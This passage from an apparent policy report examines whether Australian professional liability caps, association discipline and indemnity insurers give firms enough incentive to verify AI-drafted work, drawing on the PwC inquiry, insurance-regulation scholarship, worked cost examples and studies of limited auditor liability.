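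A fine then has to exceed what the firm saved. In the earlier AI example, a firm with a $2 million cap saves $10,000 on each job by choosing the light check over full verification. The parliamentary committee found that when Chartered Accountants Australia and New Zealand dealt with misconduct at PwC, it could fine the firm no more than $50,000. The association has since raised the maximum to $250,000. Suppose a firm does ten AI-drafted jobs a year and is reviewed every three years. It saves $300,000 between reviews, so skipping full verification would be profitable even if every review caught it and led to the maximum fine. The maximum fine exceeds the savings only if the firm does fewer than 25 such jobs between reviews, or about eight a year.

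This calculation combines the IPA's review cycle with the chartered accountants' fine, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't describe either body. Suspension or expulsion would cost a firm far more than a fine, and an expelled member would also lose the cap on later work. Discipline can therefore restore the incentive to verify if associations are willing to use their most severe penalties for a skipped check that has not yet harmed anyone. The committee's evidence about PwC, discussed below, gives some reason to doubt that they are.

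The Councils supervise the associations mainly by reading their annual reports, sending feedback and asking for more information where they see a risk. They don't look at individual files. In 2024–25 they required extra risk reporting about the building sector. They collected about $4.6 million in annual fees that year, or roughly $46 per participant, and kept their spending within their revenue.

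The Councils have the most power at renewal, because members lose the cap if their scheme expires. The Councils once offered the IPA a scheme of only two years because they had found gaps in its standards. According to Best, the IPA brought in outside lawyers, who produced a "massive list" of further gaps. It then obtained a one-year extension and overhauled its systems. Best called this the turning point for the IPA. The account is one official's recollection, and the study does not show that members' work improved as a result. Still, it is the clearest case in the interviews of the bargain working as its defenders describe, because the prospect of losing the cap made an association change how it supervised its members.

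### The studies that the Councils commissioned

The Councils have paid for three studies of the schemes' benefits. In 2022 the actuaries Taylor Fry examined the schemes of the Law Society of NSW, the chartered accountants and the valuers. The Professional Standards Councils' *Examining the benefits of professional standards schemes* reports favourable trends in complaints and in the number and size of claims, as well as improvements in the cost and availability of insurance, and links all of these to the schemes. In 2024 Taylor Fry compared the schemes with industry benchmarks. The Professional Standards Councils' *Annual Report 2023-24 snapshot* describes one result as claims experience "in line with or better than the wider market". Neither summary gives figures, and one would expect results in line with the market if the schemes made no difference.

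A fall in claims is weak evidence of better work, because the cap reduces what insurers pay on the largest claims however careful the professionals were. It probably also discourages some clients with large losses from suing. Claims for losses well below the cap would be a better test, because the cap doesn't reduce what those clients can win. If these smaller claims fell more in professions with schemes than in similar professions without them, better work would be a plausible explanation. The Councils' summaries do not divide the claims by size.

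The trend also turned in 2024, when the number of claims and notifications rose in all four sectors that the Councils track, as did complaints. Average premiums rose for 7 of the 13 associations with comparable figures. One bad year doesn't refute Taylor Fry's findings, but anyone who credits the schemes with a fall in claims should also be able to explain a rise.

The third study, by Cooper and colleagues at Griffith University, is based on eleven interviews with officials of five associations, an insurance lawyer and an insurance broker. They interviewed no clients and nobody from an association without a scheme. The researchers aimed to report participants' views of the schemes' benefits, and the participants broadly agreed that the benefits outweigh the costs. The details in the interviews are more useful than that overall judgment.

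Andrew Sharpe, the insurance lawyer, helped to set up the first valuers' scheme in 2010. He said that claims against valuers had since fallen from a very high number to a relatively small one, and partly credited the compulsory training. He added that consolidation among valuation firms had sped up the change. The cap arrived at the same time as the training, and claims against valuers tend to depend on whether property prices are falling. With so many causes, one profession's history is not enough to establish what the training achieved.

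Sharpe's account of settlements supports the critics at least as much as the defenders. He said that around 80% of professional indemnity cases settle at mediation, and that the cap matters more in those negotiations than in court. A few of his clients had faced claims well above their caps, and all of those cases settled below the cap, although he could only speculate about the other side's reasons. Cooper and colleagues count early settlement as a benefit, and it does save legal costs, but it also means that a firm may expect to pay less than its cap. If a firm with a $2 million cap expects to settle for $1.5 million, a 0.5% risk of error justifies spending only $7,500 on extra checking, compared with $10,000 if it expected to pay the full cap. Uncapped claims settle at a discount too, so the cap accounts for only part of the difference.

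The broker, Leigh Harper, said that if members document their advice well, a claim worth $2 million might settle for $1 million, which leaves more money in the premium pool. Good records can improve advice, but they also make any advice easier to defend, so an insurer's costs could fall while clients suffered the same losses. An AI log, for example, might protect a firm in a dispute even if nobody had read the sources it lists.

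The officials acknowledged that they could conclude little from complaints. Complaints against IPA members had gone up, mainly because regulators had become more active. A fall at CPA Australia could mean that its education was working or that clients were complaining to the tax practitioners' regulator instead. In New South Wales, a new online form may have led to more complaints about solicitors. The participants also did not agree that schemes had made insurance cheaper. Sheila Kushe of the valuers' institute said premiums had not fallen for scheme members, and Sharpe said insurers wait for claims to fall before they reduce prices.

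Kushe also reported that in 2021 the valuers' association used improved claims data to justify lower caps, some of them half the previous level, and that members became keener on the scheme. This is a problem for the idea of a bargain, because if supervision reduces claims, the association can ask for a lower cap, and each member then has less money at stake in the next job.

Cooper and colleagues also offer a theoretical defence. They draw on the psychologist James Rest, who argued that acting ethically involves several separate tasks, such as noticing a problem, reasoning about it and having the skill to act, and that people can fail at any of them. On their view, reviews, complaints data and training help professionals with each task, and a scheme is one strand in a "bird's nest" of safeguards that support one another. This is a good answer to the view that people are careful only because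 they fear damages. An overworked accountant who trusts an AI summary late at night has probably not thought about the cap at all. But a firm's partners consider the budget when they decide how many hours to allow for checking.

### What critics said after the PwC affair

The schemes came under more hostile scrutiny after it emerged in 2023 that PwC had misused confidential information about government tax plans. A parliamentary committee that deals with corporate regulation held an inquiry into the audit and consulting industry and published its final report on 7 November 2024, according to the accounting profession's ethics board, APESB (2024).

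The committee found several failures of professional supervision. The chartered accountants' association took no disciplinary action against one of the partners at the centre of the affair, partly because he had resigned his membership, which he should not have been able to do. The tax practitioners' regulator did not know that he was a member, so it never notified the association. The committee also pointed to a conflict of interest, since the associations discipline the members they represent and collect fees from.

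The case concerned confidentiality, and failing to check AI output is less serious. But the association failed to act against a senior figure in a national scandal, so it is unlikely to be better at spotting a partner in a small practice who has stopped checking footnotes.

The committee was also concerned that the accountants' professional code may not apply to the many consultants, data scientists and other specialists employed by the largest accounting firms. This concern applies directly to AI. The firms replied that their partners or their internal policies were subject to the code or to similar standards. However, the cap also covers a member's employees, so a data scientist who is not eligible for membership can work under the firm's cap without personally owing the association any duties. The AI errors that came to light in 2025 in Deloitte's report for the Australian government were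 also in consulting work.

Despite this criticism, the committee said little about caps when it discussed the accounting bodies, and its five-paragraph description of their schemes did not mention that they limit liability. It made four recommendations about these bodies: publish their reports to the Councils, review their disciplinary processes and perhaps hand them to a single independent body, reserve the title "accountant" for qualified members, and consider how a new national body should handle ethical standards. An independent disciplinary body might well make supervision more credible. Publishing the reports would also help, because clients currently cannot find out whether an association has told the Councils anything about AI. Vicki Stylianou, a senior IPA official, told Cooper and colleagues that some parliamentarians seemed to misunderstand what the legislation was or did, and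 that some thought the Councils were a regulator like the one for financial services.

The Australian Government (2026) replied to the committee in February and "noted" all 40 recommendations, which commits it to nothing. It said it would keep considering issues from its 2024 consultation on accounting, auditing and consulting firms, including conflicts of interest, regulators' powers, the resilience of the audit market and protection for whistleblowers. It did not mention liability caps or professional standards schemes. Neither the tougher oversight nor the break-up of the largest firms that Jha reported on in July 2026 would in itself change what a firm owes for a careless mistake. The public dispute over the cap that year was about dishonest partners rather than ordinary care.

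### Tying the cap to careful use of AI

The law already gives the Councils and the associations several ways to make the cap depend on how members use AI, but there is no published evidence that they have used any of them. AI was a theme at the Councils' forums in July 2024, and in December 2025 the Councils held a forum on AI alone. The Professional Standards Councils' *Professional Standards Forum on artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that this forum covered invented output, privacy and emerging guardrails, and it announces no new rule or condition for schemes.

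The easiest step would be to change the annual report. The Councils revised their reporting template in 2024 and could revise it again to ask each association how many claims and complaints involved AI, and how its reviewers test whether members check AI output. Associations would then need to collect this information. It would take a few years to build up, but insurers and associations couldn't dismiss it as another profession's experience.

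An association could also use the standards it sets for members' insurance. A policy term that excludes losses connected with AI can remove the cap too. For a large firm with assets, that would restore the incentive to be careful, but a small practice could not pay, and its client might get almost nothing. Requiring every policy to cover AI-related losses would protect the small firm's client but also restore the large firm's cap. The requirement would do more to encourage care if it came with a duty to verify.

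Some schemes already vary the cap with how risky the work is. The valuers have a $1 million cap for a list of low-risk valuations, which the association has extended from seven categories to ten. A scheme could similarly set a lower cap for AI-assisted work if the member documented a check of it, and a higher cap if not. The member would have to produce the record in court to get the lower cap, much as members must now prove their insurance. Nobody appears to have tested whether the Act allows a scheme to set caps on this basis, and lawyers would argue over what counted as AI-assisted.

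An association's power to set a higher cap is the most interesting of these options because it could help clients judge a firm's incentive to check its work. A client cannot see how thoroughly a firm checked its drafts, but can ask what the firm's cap is. In the AI example, a $6 million cap makes full verification the firm's cheaper choice, so a client who sees the higher cap can infer that the firm has a reason to verify. However, firms have to apply for a higher cap, and few do. In 2024 the associations recorded 111 higher caps among about 40,000 solicitors and one among about 45,000 accountants. An association could encourage more applications by making them quick and by publishing the names of firms with higher caps.

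Some members might leave if schemes demanded more. Awty said that some solicitors already decide the reporting is too much trouble because a claim above the cap is so unlikely. But a duty to verify AI work need not cost a firm more than it would pay without a cap. In the AI example, under a negligence rule, an uncapped firm chooses full verification at $25,000 a job. A capped firm with a duty to verify would pay the same, and would still have the cap if a court wrongly found it careless. The members most likely to leave are those with small jobs, who gain little from the cap.

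The Councils' strongest opportunity to act is when a scheme comes up for renewal, but they have already let it pass for most participants this decade. The schemes for New South Wales solicitors, IT specialists, chartered accountants and CPAs all began between November 2024 and August 2025. They cover more than 60,000 of the 100,000 participants and run until late 2029 or mid-2030, unless the Councils review them sooner. The solicitors' schemes in Queensland, Victoria and South Australia, which have about 17,000 participants in total, expire on 30 June 2027. In the last round, the Councils decided three to five months before each new scheme began. On that timetable, they could ask those three law societies in early 2027 how their members check what AI produces, and approve a shorter scheme for any society without a good answer.

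## The argument that insurers can regulate how professionals use AI

A professional's insurer pays when a client sues, so it has a stronger financial reason to find out how the firm checks what AI produces than a professional body, which loses little money when it overlooks a member's careless work. Insurers that act on this incentive could supply some of the care that a liability cap removes. Scholars call this regulation by insurance, in which insurers reduce harm through prices, conditions of cover, audits and advice.

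*Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, argues that insurance often makes people more careful, contrary to the usual worry that it makes them less so (moral hazard). The Cato Institute, a think tank, published a condensed version. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer gains from every loss that the customer avoids. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can also require it, cut the premium by more than the precaution costs, and win customers from its rivals. Insurers may also know more about risk than their customers do. An accountant knows how thoroughly the staff checked a draft but has probably seen very few claims, while an insurer that covers thousands of accountants can learn which shortcuts lead to claims.

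*Insuring AI* (Lior, 2022) extended the argument to businesses that use AI. Lior expects insurers to adjust their existing policies rather than invent a special one for AI, and to require businesses to meet safety standards in return for cover. Many existing policies already cover AI risks, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). But Lior's argument depends on liability, because businesses that can't be held liable have no reason to buy cover, and Lior thinks insurers would have the most influence under strict liability. Australian professionals are mostly liable only if they are negligent, and only up to a cap, so their insurers start with less influence than Lior hopes for.

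Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, compares insurers with private auditors whom AI developers would choose and pay. Such an auditor wants repeat business and so has a reason to grade leniently, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer that misjudges a risk has to pay the claims. Insurers have the same advantage over professional associations, which collect fees from the members they discipline. But Weil cautions that a premium is a reliable signal of risk only to the extent that the insurer's own capital is at stake. Weil has catastrophes in mind, but in a profession with capped liability the problem begins at much smaller losses, because the insurer has no stake in any loss above the cap. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argued more generally that insurance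 probably won't work without liability behind it.

### How insurers can influence a firm

An insurer's basic tool is price. It can charge less to firms that trace every figure in an AI draft to its source, and let each firm decide whether the discount is worth the trouble. Ben-Shahar and Logue favor this because firms that can check at low cost will do so and others will not, whereas a regulator usually has to impose one rule on everyone. Insurers can also raise a firm's premium after a claim, but they learn slowly about a small practice this way, because a firm with twenty jobs a year and a 0.5% chance of a serious error in each would make one such error a decade on average.

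A condition of cover is a precaution the firm must take for the insurer to pay, such as having a qualified person check every citation. A firm that breaks a condition can lose the whole policy, not only a discount.

Audits let the insurer check whether the firm does what it promised. Pollution insurers send engineers to inspect how landfills are built and run, and a professional indemnity insurer could likewise read a sample of the firm's files. Ben-Shahar and Logue defend a cheaper method, in which the insurer accepts the answers on the application form, investigates only the few firms that later make a claim, and cancels the policy if an important answer was false. A firm that ticked "we verify all AI output" would then risk losing its cover with every draft it left unchecked. The method can be unfair, since an insurer might write a vague question to have an excuse to cancel later, and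 Ben-Shahar and Logue rely on the courts to punish that.

Insurers also give advice. Negligence law requires reasonable care but doesn't specify how long a partner should spend on an AI-drafted valuation. An insurer can turn that standard into a list of checks. Like the associations' training, this advice would mainly help firms that don't know how AI systems fail.

As a last resort, insurers can refuse to insure a professional. An Australian professional whose scheme requires a policy would then lose the liability cap as well. Insurers rarely need to refuse a whole firm, because they can decline to cover one kind of work, such as unsupervised AI advice.

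In *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, Baker and Swedloff add research and dealings with public regulators to the list. Lawyers' insurance is one of their five case studies.

The best evidence in Ben-Shahar and Logue's article comes from fuel storage tanks. *Outsourcing regulation* reports that a change of law forced tank owners to move from government clean-up funds to private insurers, who charged according to risk. Accidents fell by more than 20%, which meant about 3,000 fewer leaks over eight years in Michigan alone. This is good evidence that insurance priced by risk prevents more accidents than insurance that ignores it. But the owners had cover both before and after the change, so the study doesn't compare them with uninsured owners, who would have had to pay for everything themselves.

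The example closest to professional work is tax liability insurance, which pays if the tax authority rejects the treatment a company has claimed for a deal. Before selling a policy, the insurer hires outside tax lawyers, often among the best in the field, to judge independently of the company's own advisers whether the treatment will stand. This makes sense because each policy covers one transaction, which the insurer studies in advance, and a large tax bill can justify the cost of a second opinion. A professional indemnity policy, by contrast, covers a year of a firm's work, most of which the insurer will never see.

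American doctors' insurers seem to have used fewer of these tools. *Liability and Liability Insurance*, an older economics paper on medical malpractice, describes policies with high limits and no deductible (or excess). Insurers also took past claims into account less often than the statistics would have allowed.

### What happened with cyber insurance

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two American insurance scholars, are the leading sceptics of this argument. Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* discusses several of their objections. One is that competition discourages insurers from investing in safety. If an insurer spends money teaching an accounting firm to verify AI drafts, a rival can offer the improved firm a lower premium and take the benefit. Another is that a deductible is the uninsured part of a loss, so it is odd to credit insurance with the care it produces.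 Both objections reflect a suspicion that insurers mostly correct carelessness that insurance caused.

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff use cyber insurance, which covers data breaches and other attacks on computer systems, as a test case. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to work out how to expand the market. Officials hoped that insurers would collect data on attacks, learn which defences worked and reward companies that adopted them. Schwarcz and Wolff report that the market grew but did little to improve security.

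Cyber insurers struggled largely because they could not see how careful their customers were. They sent out long questionnaires, but a company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) while leaving it off some old accounts. Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry, so companies learned that better security would not save them money. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, add that brokers and clients pressed for light assessments, and insurers agreed for fear of losing customers. Insurers did not foresee the surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they responded by doubling or tripling many premiums.

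An insurer's form might ask whether a firm has an AI policy, and the firm could truthfully say yes. The insurer would not learn from the form that the partner had one hour to check sixty pages. The Washington think tank CSIS describes the same problem for AI cover generally in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. CSIS says insurers cannot see which models their customers run, or whether the controls customers claim to have exist. It calls this the most fundamental obstacle and notes that the cyber insurance market took roughly 20 years to mature without ever solving it.

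Insurers can also cut their costs without making anyone safer. In some cyber cases, the lawyers they supplied discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had failed, because a plaintiff might use the record. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same with AI. For a professional firm, this might mean advice to delete the prompts and early drafts that show how an error got in. Deleting them would make the firm harder to sue, but would also keep other partners from learning from the mistake.

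Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replied to Schwarcz and Wolff. Trout works for a start-up that sells AI insurance, which is a reason for some caution, although the research preceded the job. Trout says that cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously and agree on certain controls to require. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, nervous insurers also helped make multi-factor authentication standard. Conditions of cover eventually led customers to take some precautions that prices had failed to encourage.

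Scanning doesn't transfer well to professionals' use of AI, because an insurer can probe a customer's network from outside but can't check that way whether a partner compared a tax rate with the legislation. Requiring a particular control transfers better. "A named person traces every authority to its source" is about as definite as "turn on multi-factor authentication", and it stays useful when the firm changes to a new AI model.

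Trout also argues that crude prices do some good, because a premium that rises with the size of a business discourages too much risky activity. Cyber insurers have made a profit by pricing this way. In 2017, the year of the costly NotPetya attack, American cyber insurers paid out only about a third of their premiums in claims. This profit shows that insurers charged enough in total, but not that any customer became safer. Revenue is also a poor measure of professionals' activity if AI lowers their fees. A firm that does the same forty valuations for a quarter less money would look like a smaller risk to an insurer that prices by income.

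### Discounts compared with conditions of cover

Suppose, in the argument's favor, that the insurer can see everything. In the earlier AI example, full verification raises the cost of checking from $5,000 to $25,000 and cuts the chance of a $10 million error from 0.5% to 0.1%. The firm's liability is capped at $2 million, and it is insured for the same amount.

A fair premium equals the claims the insurer expects to pay. For each job, that is $10,000 with the light check and $2,000 with full verification. Full verification would save the firm $8,000 in premium but cost $20,000 more than the light check, so the firm keeps the light check.

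The discount is this small because the cap limits the insurer's losses as well as the firm's. Verification prevents $40,000 of expected loss, but the insurer would have borne only $8,000 of it. With no cap and $10 million of cover, the fair discount would be $40,000 and the firm would verify. The discount covers the cost of verifying only if the cap and the cover are both at least $5 million.

(These premiums assume that the insurer pays for every serious error that gets through. Under the negligence rule, a firm that verifies owes nothing, and the discount is $8,000 or $10,000 depending on whether the client has to prove that carelessness caused the loss. Neither is enough.)

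So for a firm rich enough to pay the cap itself, a perfectly priced policy leaves the same weak incentive as the cap alone. Imperfect pricing weakens it further. If the insurer can't tell which firms verify and charges everyone $6,000, verifying doesn't lower the premium. The firm then risks only its excess, and with an excess of $20,000 the extra checking is worth $80 to it.

Now suppose the insurer makes full verification a condition of cover and charges $2,000. A firm that does only the light check and makes the $10 million mistake has no cover for it. Since the cap depends on having a policy that covers the liability, the firm may lose the cap too. If it does, its expected loss is 0.5% of $10 million, or $50,000, so full verification is much cheaper.

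The table gives the firm's expected cost for each job, leaving out the excess and any loss of reputation.

| Arrangement | Light check | Full verification |
|---|---|---|
| $2m cap and cover, premium depends on checking | $15,000 | $27,000 |
| $2m cap and cover, same premium for every firm | $11,000 | $31,000 |
| No cap, $10m cover, premium depends on checking | $55,000 | $35,000 |
| $2m cap and cover, verification a condition, firm can pay $10m | $57,000 | $27,000 |
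| $2m cap and cover, verification a condition, firm has only $300,000 | $8,500 | $27,000 |

The condition works only if the firm has enough to lose, which on these figures means at least $4 million in assets. A practice with $300,000 in assets has an expected loss of $1,500 from breaking the condition, and would break it. Its client would then also lose the insurer's $2 million.

The insurer could pay the client anyway and then recover the money from the firm. But the cap would probably still apply, because the policy would still cover the client's claim. The firm would then risk $2 million instead of $10 million. Its expected loss would be $10,000, so it would go back to the light check. In this example, the threat of losing the cap does more to make a large firm verify than the threat of losing the insurance.

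The insurer must also be able to observe the work and enforce the condition. It doesn't have to watch every job, since it can ask for the file after a claim. If it discovers the breach in at least 40% of cases, verifying is still the better choice for the firm. Under section 54 of Australia's *Insurance Contracts Act 1984*, an insurer may refuse a claim for a breach after the contract was made that could have contributed to the loss, but not if the policyholder proves that it didn't. Full verification would still have missed one in five of these errors, so a firm that could always prove when its breach made no difference would have an expected loss of $40,000, double the cost of verifying.

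It is less clear why any insurer would sell this policy. Ben-Shahar and Logue expect insurers to win customers by requiring precautions that cost less than the discount customers get for taking them. Here the precaution costs $20,000 a job and the fair discount is $8,000. A firm would pay $27,000 a job for the precaution and the premium together, or $15,000 under a rival's policy without the condition, so it would choose the rival. To offer a discount that covered the precaution, the insurer would have to value each dollar of avoided claims at $2.50.

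Correlated errors could lead an insurer to demand more care with AI than any single firm would choose. If one faulty AI system put the same mistake into the work of fifty insured firms, and each claim reached $2 million, the insurer would owe $100 million at once. Insurers have to hold capital against losses that arrive together, so avoiding those losses is worth more to them than the average cost of the claims. But an insurer could also respond to this risk by refusing to cover AI errors.

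### The conditions for success, applied to professional firms

Trout's main contribution to the debate is to replace the list of insurance's successes and failures with conditions for when it works. Insurance can improve on ordinary incentives only where something has already weakened them. How much it improves them depends on who buys it, what risk it covers, who sells it, and how insurers compete.

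Trout sees less scope for insurers to regulate when the victims are customers, because customers who want safe products already push firms towards care. This weakens the case for insurers regulating professionals, since most victims of bad professional advice are clients. But in the economic models Trout reviews, the shortfall in care is larger when customers can't judge safety, as professionals' clients usually can't. Insurers have more scope in auditing, where investors who never hired the auditor rely on the audit.

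Insurers put much more effort into large commercial customers than into small businesses, because inspecting a customer costs money whatever the size of its policy. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. Australia's highest cap is $75 million, and most small practices need only $1.5 million or $2 million of cover. The largest firms can expect questions about their AI controls from someone who understands the answers, while a suburban accountant can expect only to fill in a form. Voluntary monitoring might help with the smaller firms. An American study that Trout cites found that drivers who let insurers track them in the hope of a discount were safer to begin with and then became 30% safer. A practice might similarly agree to share its verification records, although the example suggests that the discount would seldom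 cover the cost of much extra checking.

The risk from professionals' use of AI suits regulation by insurers in some ways but not others. AI mistakes in professional work are mostly accidents, so insurers needn't outguess an attacker who changes tactics, as they must with ransomware. But the technology changes quickly, which makes last year's claims a poor guide to future ones. Claims are also slow to arrive, and Trout notes that long delays break the link between a policyholder's conduct and its premium. The "claims-made" policies common in professional indemnity add to the problem because they cover claims that arrive during the policy year, whenever the mistake happened. An insurer that pays for better checking in 2026 may have lost the customer by the time a claim would have arrived in 2029.

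The effect of insurance also depends on the size of the losses. In the pollution studies that Trout collects, insurance seems to reduce accidents when the possible losses are catastrophic, as with oil spills, but has a weak or even harmful effect on small, frequent pollution. Under a liability cap, even a professional disaster is only a medium-sized loss for the insurer. When a risk of that size is new, insurers tend to sell limited cover and wait to learn from the claims, and competition for customers may lead them to charge too little in the meantime.

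Another weakness is that under fault-based liability, an insurer can reduce its payments either by preventing mistakes or by making them harder to prove. This is why Trout, like Lior, prefers strict liability. Few people would propose strict liability for all professional advice, because clients can lose money on sound advice too. A narrower rule making firms always liable for invented sources in their work would leave much less to dispute.

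Even sceptics accept that specialist insurers can reduce losses. Trout finds the best record among mutuals, which their policyholders own, and cites research on the mutuals of large American law firms. The owners pay for one another's mistakes, so they have a reason to ask one another difficult questions. A general insurer that sells accountants' cover alongside shop and vehicle policies has less reason to learn how AI systems invent case law.

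An insurer with no rivals keeps the benefit of its safety work, and the evidence suggests that monopoly insurers do invest more in prevention. But Trout expects such an insurer to bring the worst firms up to the usual standard and to have little interest in raising the standard itself. Courts tend to measure negligence against common practice, so if hardly anyone in a profession fully verifies AI drafts, a light check may pass as reasonable. An insurer that covers the whole profession could save money by leaving it that way.

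Solicitors in Victoria have a compulsory insurer, which already meets the state's law society and legal regulator about cyber risk. Because firms cannot leave for a cheaper rival, it could require a named person to trace every authority in an AI-assisted document. Accountants choose between competing insurers, and any one of them would find it hard to impose such a condition alone. The accountants' associations could solve this by adding the condition to the minimum insurance standards for their schemes, so that every approved policy included it. The insurers would then be enforcing the associations' rule, and the associations would have to decide what happens to the client of a small practice that breaks it.

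## What happened to audit quality where auditors' liability was limited

Auditors offer the closest real test of whether limited liability makes professionals less careful. An auditor checks a company's accounts and signs an opinion on whether investors can rely on them, which is similar to verifying an AI draft. Governments have limited auditors' liability in several ways, and researchers can look for effects in the accounts that audited companies publish. None of the studies below covers an Australian scheme, and the limits they test only partly resemble the Australian cap.

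### How auditors' liability came to be limited

Open claims against Britain's six largest audit firms rose from 3 in 1983 to 627 in 1993, according to figures cited in *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets* (Lennox and Li, 2012). Joint and several liability added to auditors' risk, because an auditor who was only slightly at fault could have to pay for the whole loss if the company's directors had no money.

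Some countries responded with caps, including five members of the European Union by 2006, according to London Economics' *Study on the Economic Impact of Auditors' Liability Regimes* (2006), commissioned by the European Commission. Germany, Belgium and Slovenia set fixed amounts. Austria's cap rose with the size of the client, and Greece's with the audit firm's fee income, as CPA Australia's does with practice income. Germany's caps do not protect an auditor who deliberately breaks the rules, and France allows no limit at all, according to *Auditor liability limitation outside the UK*, an overview by ICAEW, the English accountants' institute.

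Britain let audit firms become limited liability partnerships (LLPs) in 2001, which protects the personal wealth of partners who did nothing wrong. Since 2008 it has also let a company and its auditor agree by contract to limit the auditor's liability. Australia introduced proportionate liability in 2004, so an auditor who is 20% to blame pays 20% of the loss.

Australia's federal government had earlier opposed caps. In *Part 5*, its 2002 reform paper on auditors, the Australian Treasury said the government was "unconvinced" by them because a cap would leave less money to compensate victims and would privilege professionals, since everyone else would still owe full damages. The Treasury also thought that professional bodies should require insurance and risk management as good practice, without a cap as the reward. The schemes' defenders now rely on that exchange to justify caps. The government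 proposed proportionate liability instead, and wanted to let auditors operate as companies.

Most states and the federal parliament accepted caps within two years anyway, probably more because of the insurance market than because of any new evidence about care. The chartered accountants' institute had told the government that premiums for small firms with no past claims and no audit work were rising by at least 100% to 300%.

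London Economics examined the auditors' fear that a single claim could ruin a firm. It found that commercial insurance in Europe would cover less than 5% of the largest claims, five of which exceeded €785 million. It estimated that a loss of €170 million to €540 million would ruin one of the four big British firms, depending on the firm and on how long its partners would accept lower pay. Australia's highest cap, $75 million, is well below the lowest estimate, although Australian firms are smaller than British ones.

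London Economics also noted that a high cap would keep the largest firms focused on quality but would not attract smaller firms to bid for large audits. A cap low enough to attract them might leave the largest firms with too little incentive to be careful, so one cap could not serve both purposes.

The Commission's 2008 recommendation let each country choose how to limit auditors' liability. Any limit should cover claims by investors as well as by the client, should not apply to intentional breaches, and should still allow victims fair compensation.

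### What researchers can measure

Nobody outside an audit firm can see how carefully it worked, so researchers use indirect measures. The most common one relies on accruals, the entries that account for the difference between a company's profit and its cash flow. For example, an unpaid sale adds to profit but not to cash. Managers have to estimate many of these entries, which gives them room to make the results look better. Researchers predict a normal level of accruals for each company from its sales growth, its property and equipment, and industry patterns that year. They call the rest abnormal and assume that a careful auditor would have resisted some of it.

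Abnormal accruals are a rough guide to audit quality. An honest company that is changing fast can have unusual accruals, and managers choose the entries, while the auditor only decides whether to object. Managers can also reach a profit target by changing the business, for example by postponing research, which leaves the accruals looking normal.

A restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, is a clearer sign of error. But companies only correct errors that somebody finds, so a more thorough auditor may even increase the number of restatements by discovering last year's mistakes.

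Researchers also count how often auditors qualify their opinions or add warnings. An auditor who checks less carefully will give more clean opinions, but a nervous auditor may add warnings mainly for self-protection.

Fees are the hardest measure to interpret. A higher fee can pay for more hours of work or cover the risk of a lawsuit, and a limit on liability would reduce the charge for that risk even if the auditor worked just as hard. According to *Do Clients Get What They Pay For?* (2018), the evidence is mixed on whether unusually high fees go with better audits.

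### British firms that became limited liability partnerships

Lennox and Li studied the British reform of 2001, which let audit firms become limited liability partnerships (LLPs). If an ordinary partnership with $50 million in assets loses a $150 million lawsuit, the partners lose the $50 million and may have to pay up to $100 million more from their own savings and houses, including partners who had no part in the audit. In an LLP, they still lose the $50 million, but beyond that only the negligent partner's personal wealth is at risk.

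The study covered 392,987 audits between 1999 and 2008 by 95 firms, of which 38 became LLPs and 57 kept unlimited liability. Lennox and Li compared changes at the firms that switched with changes at the other firms over the same years. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes any fixed difference between the firms and any trend that affected all of them.

| Outcome after a firm became an LLP | Estimated change | Statistically significant? |
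|---|---|---|
| Warnings or qualifications in audit opinions | Slightly fewer | No |
| Clients' abnormal accruals (size, ignoring sign) | Up 0.1% of assets | No |
| Audit fee, other things equal | Up 1.2% | No |
| Number of clients | Up about 10% | No |
| Share of clients listed on a stock exchange | Up 0.6 percentage points | Yes |
| Share of audit fees from listed clients | Up 2.7 percentage points | Yes |
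| Clients' liabilities as a share of their assets | Up 4 percentage points | Yes |

By these measures the LLPs' audits did not get worse. Clients did not leave or demand a discount, and the fee estimate rules out a fall of more than about 2%. But the firms took on riskier work. The share of their clients that were listed companies rose by 0.6 percentage points, which is large given that the average was only 1.6% before the switch. This fits Shavell's point that people who cannot be made to pay for all the harm they cause engage in too many risky activities. If the same holds for AI, a cap might affect which jobs a firm gives to an AI system more than how well the firm checks each one.

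The firms chose whether to become LLPs, which is a problem for the study because a firm that planned to cut corners might have switched for protection. When Lennox and Li asked the firms for their reasons, all 14 switching firms that replied said they wanted to protect their partners' assets. Of the 11 other firms that replied, 8 said they had not switched because they wanted to keep their accounts private, and an LLP has to publish them. The replies are few, but they suggest that the two groups differed more over privacy than over plans for quality.

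A more serious difficulty in applying the result to Australia is that an LLP still owes the full amount of a claim, and the partner who signs a bad audit can still lose everything. That partner has more reason to be careful than before, because good work now protects the family home whatever the other partners do. At the same time, the partners have less reason to monitor one another. Lennox and Li point out that these opposing effects may have cancelled out. An Australian cap limits what both the firm and the negligent partner owe, so it does not strengthen the partner's own incentive to be careful.

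A Chinese study that Lennox and Li discuss comes closer to that situation. Firth and colleagues examined audits from 2000 to 2004 and found that auditors in limited companies were less likely to issue warnings or qualifications than auditors in unlimited partnerships. Lennox and Li suggest that this happened because a company shields the negligent auditor too, or because China's other safeguards on audits were weaker than Britain's. The first explanation counts against Australian caps, but Australia has less to fear if the second is right. The two studies cannot show which is right.

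### Caps in Europe and agreements in America

London Economics compared companies in European countries with and without liability caps. It found no effect on abnormal accruals, and no reliable effect on what companies paid to raise money from investors. Most of the audit firms and companies it surveyed also expected a cap to make no difference, but most institutional investors feared worse audits. The opinions of auditors and investors are weak evidence, because auditors have an interest in denying that caps matter and investors bear the losses that a cap leaves uncompensated.

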